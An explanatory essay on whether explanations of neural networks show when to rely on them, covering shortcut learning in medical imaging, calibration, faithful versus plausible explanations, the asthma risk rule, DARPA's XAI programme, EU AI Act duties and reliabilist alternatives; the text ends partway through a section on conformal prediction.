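# Can explanations of a neural network's knowledge show when to trust its decisions?

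## Three questions about a trained network: what it learned, why it answered, when to rely on it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so no programmer writes the rule the network follows. Networks are now used to interpret medical images and steer cars, and many score well on tests. But a network can score well with a bad rule that happens to fit the test examples and fails on others. Many researchers therefore hold that, before anyone relies on a network where safety is at stake, people should be able to check what it has learned, why it gives a particular answer, and where it succeeds or fails. A research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, made such questions prominent. This position has two main rivals. Some researchers think thorough testing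 and well-measured uncertainty are enough, even without explanations. Others want models that people can understand from the start, instead of explanations of opaque ones.

### Weights and activations

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of ways to prove and explain network decisions, use a network small enough to work through by hand. Two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, feed two internal units, which feed two more, which feed two outputs:

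z₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = σ(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = σ(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The function σ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the multipliers in these lines (1, 3, −1, 2 and so on), and they stay fixed once training ends. For the input (1, 0), the four internal units have the values 1, 1, 4 and 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9. The four internal values are called activations. The network computes them for each input, so they can change from one input to the next. If the network is a classifier, the larger output determines its answer.

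The rule these weights implement isn't visible in the list of multipliers, but a little algebra reveals it. Neither z₃ nor z₄ can be negative, so y₁ is never below zero and y₂ is never above it. The second class can therefore tie but never win, so the network gives everybody the same answer.

Real networks get their weights from training. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from random weights or weights from an earlier task and runs labelled examples through the network. It measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this, often many thousands of times. The procedure never writes down a rule, and it cannot distinguish a sensible rule from a silly one if both fit the labels. The result is learned knowledge, meaning the information and rules that training has stored in the weights and that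 the network can use.

The algebra that worked on the toy network has no practical equivalent for full-size networks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, which is small by present standards. Anyone can print all these numbers, but Zech and colleagues still described the available tools for finding which features drove a prediction as inexact. Researchers have since built other tools that extract information from activations instead of weights.

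### An invented pneumonia classifier

The following case is invented and simpler than any real one. A hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on chest images of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. A small scanner marker appears in the corner of 90% of the ill patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients' images, perhaps because one scanner is on the ward with the sickest patients. The classifier has learned only the rule "marker means pneumonia". At a second hospital, the marker appears on half the images in each group.

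| Patients | Marker | No marker | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 500 ill | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| First hospital, 500 healthy | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Second hospital, 500 ill | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Second hospital, 500 healthy | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The rule scores 90% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, where a coin would do as well.

This network has learned to treat a marker as a sign of pneumonia, without using anything about the lungs. This is a fact about the whole model, and it is equally true at both hospitals.

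The network answered "pneumonia" for one woman at the first hospital because her image carries the marker. She does have pneumonia, so the answer is correct, but the reason is medically worthless. If the marker had been cropped out, the network would have given the opposite answer for the same lungs.

A doctor can rely on the network nine times in ten at the first hospital and not at all at the second. Nobody could work out those figures from the rule alone, because they also depend on how often the marker goes with the illness at each hospital. Nobody could infer the rule from the 90% score either, since a network that examined lungs with moderate skill could get the same score. More generally, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from.

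Here, an explanation is a human-readable account of what a model has learned or why it gave an answer. In the invented case, the two kinds are almost the same because the network has only one rule. A real network has many rules, and an account of the whole model may not show which of them decided the case on the doctor's screen. An account of one answer also may not apply to the next patient. Researchers use terms for these two kinds loosely, but Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that "interpretability" usually refers to explaining how the model works, and they use "explainability" mainly for single decisions.

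An explanation can help a user decide when to rely on a model even if the model's overall accuracy is no better than chance. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that is right only half the time, as a random guesser would be. An explanation reveals that it is more often right for some groups of people than for others. The model is no more accurate than before, but a user can now anticipate which answers are likely to be correct. This works only if something the user can see in each case indicates whether the answer is likely to be correct. The marker rule at the second hospital fails that condition, because half the patients there are ill whether or not their images have a marker. Knowing the rule usefully teaches a doctor to ignore the classifier there, but she still can't pick out its correct answers.

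### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The marker is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) deliberately created a very simple shortcut by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures, and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind, over at least these two others.

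Moving the shapes around and switching from the first hospital to the second are both cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so the shortcut is present in both.

Zech and colleagues found a case similar to the marker example in real hospitals. They report their results as AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance,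 and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The researchers then trained a separate network to recognise the source hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two institutions. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cutting out the token would not have solved the problem.

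A further experiment strongly supports the shortcut explanation. Zech and colleagues drew new training samples in which only the pneumonia rates differed. With 5% pneumonia at both institutions, the network scored about the same on familiar sources (0.739) as on Indiana (0.732). With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the familiar score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is clear enough that making the hospital's identity a more useful clue raised the network's score on familiar sources and lowered it on Indiana.

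Newer networks still have this problem. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied a model that highlights where a surgeon can safely cut during gallbladder removal. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone, so in the training images an instrument is a good sign that the area around it is safe. The model's predictions changed when the instruments moved and the tissue stayed still. If the highlighted zone follows the instrument, the model could mark an unsafe area as safe when a novice holds the instrument there.

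### Calibration

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, but that number alone may not show when to rely on them. Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, perfect calibration means P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

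Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their day were badly overconfident. That finding is now partly out of date, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports later families of networks that are both accurate and well calibrated.

However, a classifier that is well calibrated at one hospital can be overconfident at another. If the marker classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, where 450 of the 500 patients with a marker are ill and 450 of the 500 without one are healthy. At the second hospital its confidence is still 0.9, but it is right half the time, so its calibration error is 0.4. The usual methods for correcting calibration would not help, because they adjust the confidence on held-out data and, as Guo and colleagues state, assume that those data come from the same distribution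 as the test cases.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the developers add a component, trained on radiologists' reports, that writes a one-sentence explanation under each diagnosis. Under the ill woman's image it writes "Clouding in the lower left lung." She does have clouding there, and the radiologist agrees. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but it is not faithful, because it does not match what the model computes. A faithful explanation would mention the marker, which would alarm anyone who read it.

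Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show her. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

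A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlighted words played no special part in any decision. So an explanation might help a doctor decide when to rely on a model while giving her a false account of why it answered.

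Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so leave something out. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for a given model and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

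### Warranted trust and appropriate reliance

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define trust in terms of a "contract", meaning any stated expectation of a model, such as "classifies correctly at this hospital" or "does not discriminate by race". A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. People can therefore trust a model that isn't trustworthy, for instance because a vendor has persuaded them to, or fail to trust one that is.

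On this account, trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The account's example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its screen design looks expensive. Her trust would stay the same if someone made the model much worse, so it is unwarranted even if the model is good and never fails her. The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

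Suppose a doctor at the second hospital trusts the marker classifier because it scored 90% at the first. If it were replaced with a network that examines lungs and scores 90% at both hospitals, accuracy at her hospital would rise from 50% to 90%, but her trust would not change, because her only evidence is the score from the first hospital. Her trust tracked performance at the first hospital, where it was warranted, but she extended it to a contract nobody had tested, that the model would perform as well at her own.

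Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A person may understand the model's real reasoning and judge it to be good, or she may see the model pass an evaluation on cases similar to those it will later be used on. They also count warranted distrust as a success, so a faithful explanation can succeed by leading the doctor to stop trusting the marker classifier.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios to measure it in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. Both require a person to answer alone first, then again after seeing the model's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects when the model is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of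 initially right answers that the person keeps when the model is wrong. If a doctor starts out wrong on 20 patients whom the model gets right, and switches to the correct answer on 15, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she starts out right on 10 patients whom the model gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 4, her relative self-reliance is 0.4.

Neither ratio means much without the other. A doctor who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a doctor who always ignores it scores the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research so far on whether they are valid across different fields.

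## The case for explaining a model before relying on it

The argument for explaining a model before relying on it has five premises:

1. A model's accuracy on test data does not settle which rule it has learned.
2. The conditions in which people use a model differ from those in which they tested it.
3. Where conditions differ, the learned rule determines whether the model's answers are still right.
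4. An explanation can reveal that rule.
5. Someone can act on what the explanation reveals, for instance by repairing the model or refusing to use it.

If all five claims hold, a hospital that skips the explanation takes an avoidable risk. The claims about accuracy, conditions of use and learned rules already have good support, and they don't depend on having a way to explain a network. The claims that an explanation can reveal the rule and that someone can act on it depend on how well current methods work. A method that works on a short list of rules may fail on a network with billions of weights.

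### Equal scores, different rules

Training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different rules with the same test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no way to choose among them.

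A model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose it predicts a number y from two measurements as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true y always equals x₁, but x₂ also equals x₁ in all the training and test data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly on this data. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights move by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

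Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 therefore end at 0.6 and 0.4, while weights that start at −0.5 and 0.9 end at −0.2 and 1.2. Both models have zero error on the test data. But on a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the right answer is 1, the first model predicts 0.6 and the second predicts −0.2. More testing on the old kind of data would not have revealed this difference.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They retrained each system, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Some scored subgroups separately, some used data from a different source, and some changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed.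 In every area, models with about the same ordinary test score differed on the stress tests. Harder tests alone should have lowered all the models' scores together, so the spread among them is good evidence that the models had learned different rules.

This supports the premises about accuracy and learned rules, but D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any required behaviour that ordinary evaluation does not guarantee, which a sceptic about explanations could accept. However, somebody has to think of the behaviour before testing for it, and in the best-known case from medicine nobody had.

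### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. But the project judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

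Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account, the researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

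The rule described the records correctly but would have been dangerous as a guide to admission. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. Every asthmatic patient in the records received intensive care, so a model that gives each of them a 5% risk is well calibrated. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, that includes the asthmatic patients, and 25% of them die.

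Testing at a second hospital would not have exposed the problem if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Even if the patients, equipment and illness stay the same, use differs from testing because the prediction now influences the treatment that produced the pattern. The same model can therefore be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

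Retraining with new random seeds would not have helped either. In the two-weight example, a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well, but here the bad one fits better, because asthma really does predict survival in the records. D'Amour and colleagues cite the asthma case as a structural failure, one they would expect identically trained models to share. They also describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's own judgement, so the model that scores best on data from the training source has to use them, though they won't be there when the model has to help make the diagnosis.

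The rule that raised the alarm in the asthma case came from a different model, so the case is not quite the success for explaining neural networks that it is often said to be. Caruana and colleagues report that researchers on the project inferred that the networks had surely learned the pattern because the rule learner had. That was probably true, given how strong the pattern was, but a shortcut in the data does not prove that a network uses it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point to a counterexample from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Popular training sets for this task let a model guess the answer from one of the two sentences alone, yet later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on that shortcut.

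The researchers rejected the networks because they could not find out what else the networks had learned, not because of the asthma rule itself. They knew several ways to fix that rule, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The networks were more accurate than the rule learner, so they might have picked up dangerous patterns that it had missed.

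Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can read in full. It calculates risk by adding up contributions from each patient characteristic and a few pairs of characteristics, and displays each contribution as a graph. They trained and tested it on records of 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can set asthma's contribution to zero or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The model's AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods compared, although none of them was a neural network.

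The graphs also revealed patterns that had gone unrecognised in the 1990s project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, so they went back to the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because rates in that range counted as normal and were entered as zero. The graphs showed only that these patterns existed, and it took someone with knowledge of hospitals to decide whether each came from the illness, the care or the record-keeping.

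So the asthma case strongly supports the premises about accuracy and use, and it shows that a readable rule can prompt a good decision. But it provides no evidence that anyone can extract such a rule from a neural network.

### DARPA's programme and its successors

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 to get such explanations from modern systems, including neural networks, and presented it to prospective research teams the following year. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists six things a user should be able to find out: why the system did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The programme was intended for people who depend on systems they didn't build, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue.

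Justifying a single output can't answer most of these questions. A user who wants to know when a system fails needs to know how it will behave on cases she hasn't seen. The programme put less priority on correcting a model's errors than on understanding the model. Gunning's slides add "perhaps" to the aim of correction and treat it as extra credit in the evaluation.

DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three strategies. Teams could alter neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, build models with a readable structure, or experiment on an opaque model from outside and fit a simpler approximation to its behaviour. Gunning and Aha also rejected automatic scoring of explanations. Under the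 evaluation plan, people would do a task using an explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, and using a standard system that offered none. Researchers would then compare the results.

The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with a graph it labelled "notional". Some of its own results went against this assumption. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, reports a technique that checks whether the evidence behind an image classifier's answer resembles the evidence it used in training. Revising answers with this check raised accuracy on a set of bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%.

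In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme's successes and failures as it ended. They found no universal solution, because different audiences need different explanations. A doctor, for example, has to explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The attempt to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational model proved too ambitious. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek concluded from these studies that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and that the effort of reading them can make people perform worse.

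By 2025 the argument had moved from the individual user to the safety of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should understand how AI systems work before those systems become powerful enough to transform society. Here the decision is whether to build or release a model at all, and developers and auditors need the explanation.

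Orgad and colleagues cite Amodei's essay among works that see the value of interpretability in AI safety. They hold that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it, which is a stronger claim than the five premises require. The argument for explaining models holds if an explanation sometimes reveals a dangerous rule that the available tests miss.

### What an explanation has to prove

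Lee and colleagues hold a moderate version of this position. They think explanations could become a form of evaluation alongside test scores if their claims meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and the interpretation still holds on different data. It is predictive if people can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

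In their example, a network translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender and picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find an internal unit that causes the masculine choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might stand for "male", or it might stand for "doctor", which would mean the network is guessing sex from profession. The training data fit both readings perfectly, so only a sentence about someone who is one but not the other, such as a woman who is a doctor, can show which reading is right.

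Here two explanations fit the same model, just as two models fitted the same data in the two-weight problem. An explanation checked only on familiar inputs can therefore fail for the same reason as the model it describes, and a developer who relies on the wrong explanation to "remove the bias" may damage something harmless.

Lee and colleagues apply the standards to four families of methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, then bases its answer on them. Attention methods show how strongly a network weights different parts of its input. Probing trains a small classifier to read specific information from a network's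 activations.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. The "no" for sparse autoencoders fits an experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, in which a feature linked to a language model's refusals was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do better on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, as it did in one study of knee X-rays. But these models need concepts that experts have defined for the task, and those concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. Attention displays do worst because, according to a criticism that Lee and colleagues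 cite, they tend to help researchers form intuitions without giving them a claim that could turn out false.

The ratings are the paper's judgements of a varied literature, not results from a common experiment, and "maybe" covers a wide range of cases. They also describe families of methods, so a particular explanation from a weak family could still pass all three tests. Even so, the table suggests that the existence of these methods doesn't prove that an explanation can reveal a network's rule, which has to be shown case by case.

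Orgad and colleagues ask instead whether anyone can act on an explanation. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability, such as accuracy or safety. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and by how much evidence there is that the action works. Repairing the asthma rule scores well on precision, because Caruana and colleagues say exactly which graph to change. Evidence that the repair works is harder to get, because it would require comparing patients under different care. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' treatment to collect such data is usually unethical.

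The right explanation depends on who has to act on it. According to Orgad and colleagues, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and gets little from a map of active pixels. A developer needs to know where an error comes from, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare explanation methods with simpler ways of getting the same result. Someone who changes a language model's behavior through its internal features should show that this works better than rewriting the instructions or training the model a little more. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which those ordinary techniques frequently did better. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

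One objection is that this standard would deprive basic research of support, since nobody can predict which discoveries will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings let people do. That seems reasonable for a research field, but it is less help to a hospital that has to decide this year whether to rely on a model, because an explanation with no bearing on that decision gives the hospital no reason to rely on it.

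An explanation can also pass only one of the two tests, because a faithful explanation may not change any decision, and an unfaithful one, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights, may improve decisions. Someone who wants to trust a model because she understands its reasoning needs an explanation that passes both.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires some explanation of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits and being able to override or stop it. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision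 based on certain high-risk systems the right to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles mentions a network's weights or activations, so it is unclear how far compliance requires a faithful account of what the network computes. Orgad and colleagues write that regulators would also need to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, a problem they call largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public.

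An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties, including Articles 13 and 14, now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and had a start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

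## The case for relying on tested performance and measured uncertainty

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although scientists don't agree on how it works. They rely on both drugs because the drugs help. Some researchers would rely on neural networks in the same way. They think a hospital needs good evidence of how often a network is right on patients like its own, and some warning when a particular answer is doubtful. They don't think the hospital needs to know the network's rule, so they can accept that a test score doesn't reveal it.

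### Treatments without mechanisms

According to *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), a critical survey of the debate, the philosopher Alex John London first set out this position for medical AI in 2019. London mainly argues that neural networks should be held to the same standard as medical treatments. Doctors have powerful treatments but patchy theories, so they judge a treatment by its results, preferably in a randomised trial, where chance decides who receives it. Regulators partly agree. Grote notes that the American Food and Drug Administration classes medical AI models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines.

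London also thinks that good explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to gentler operations because they thought that removing much more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors also had a sensible reason to try high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but a trial of this treatment stopped early because more of the people taking it developed cancer and died than in the control group.

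Demanding an explanation can also lead to deaths if it makes a hospital choose a less accurate model. If 1,000 of the people screened are ill, a model that catches 90% of them finds 30 more than a model that catches 87%. Relying on a doctor instead of an opaque network may not provide an explanation either, since clinicians often can't say what their own judgement rests on. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals also overrate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

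A doctor might accept all this about average performance and still want an explanation of the network's answer for the patient in front of her. Ghassemi and co-authors called this a "false hope" in 2021. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports, before answering the critics, their argument that explaining how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output should be accepted as true. Suppose the doctor learns from a perfectly faithful explanation that the network answered "pneumonia" because of clouding in the lower left lung. Other conditions cause clouding too, so she still needs a record of past cases to know how often the network is right when it answers for that reason. The argument is weaker when the explanation reveals a bad reason. If the network answered "pneumonia" because of a scanner marker, the doctor has grounds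 to disregard the answer without a record of past cases.

### Reliability as the ground of trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also object that many explanations come from a second program that approximates the network and displays a heat map or a decision tree. The doctor has to trust that this display matches the network, but she can't inspect the second program any better than she can inspect the network. This objection is weaker when someone can check the explanation by experiment, for instance by cropping out the marker to see whether the answer changes.

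Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can judge the process by four indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
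- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Jongsma would add transparency as an indicator. They call it "necessary" at one point, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

Grote finds the account promising but too vague to use. It sets no minimum accuracy, and its formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable process that succeeded by luck. If the previous model was poor, a slightly better one would meet this definition.

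Durán and Jongsma argue that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may trust the algorithm completely and be putting safety first.

Suppose a doctor considers an untreated infection nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. If the risk of infection is p, waiting has an expected harm of 9p and treating has an expected harm of 1 − p, so she should treat when p is above 0.1. A colleague who considers the infection only four times as bad should treat when p is above 0.2. If a model estimates the risk at 0.15, she should treat and her colleague should wait, even if both trust the estimate. Both decisions depend on the model being well calibrated,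 so that about 15% of patients given an estimate of 0.15 have the infection.

### Correcting a model's confidence

Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the network. Guo and colleagues found that a very simple method, temperature scaling, worked well on the overconfident networks they studied. A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer, then turns these scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two answers whose raw scores are a and b, the confidence in the first is

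eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before the network converts the scores to confidences. If T is 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.73. Developers choose the T that makes the confidences best fit the correct labels on cases the network didn't train on. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is largest, so the network gives the same answers, but its confidences better match how often it is right.

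T is one number for the whole model, so it can't correct errors that run in opposite directions. If the model is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults, T can improve the average and make one group worse. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The marker classifier is perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, but because its confidence never varies, a doctor can't tell which tenth of the answers to doubt.

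### Letting a model decline to answer

If a model's right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, a hospital can let the model answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off and send the other cases to a doctor. Researchers call this selective prediction. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and a cut-off lets it answer 700 of those cases.

| Cases | Number | Model's errors | Error rate |
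|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Above the cut-off | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Below the cut-off | 300 | 66 | 22% |

A random choice of 700 cases would have contained about 56 errors, so the confidence scores were informative. How much the hospital gains depends on how accurately doctors handle the other 300. If they get 10% of those wrong, they make 30 errors and the total falls from 80 to 44. But these cases are probably harder than average, and if doctors got 22% of them wrong, the total would stay at 80.

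The hospital should check the 2% error rate on cases it didn't use to choose the cut-off, because a cut-off picked for its good results will look better than it is. Even then, 14 errors in 700 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.2% to 3.3%. The errors may also be concentrated in a small group of patients. If 50 of the 700 patients have a rare lung disease and 10 of the 14 errors occur among them, their error rate is 20%. Grote similarly argues, against London, that overall performance may not settle whether a model is reliable in an individual case.

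Selective prediction works with any score that ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. The model's confidence is the obvious choice, though researchers have also tried signals from inside the network.

### Conformal prediction

Cut-offs chosen by trial and error come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the model's single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled cases that the network didn't train on and wants the set to miss the correct diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

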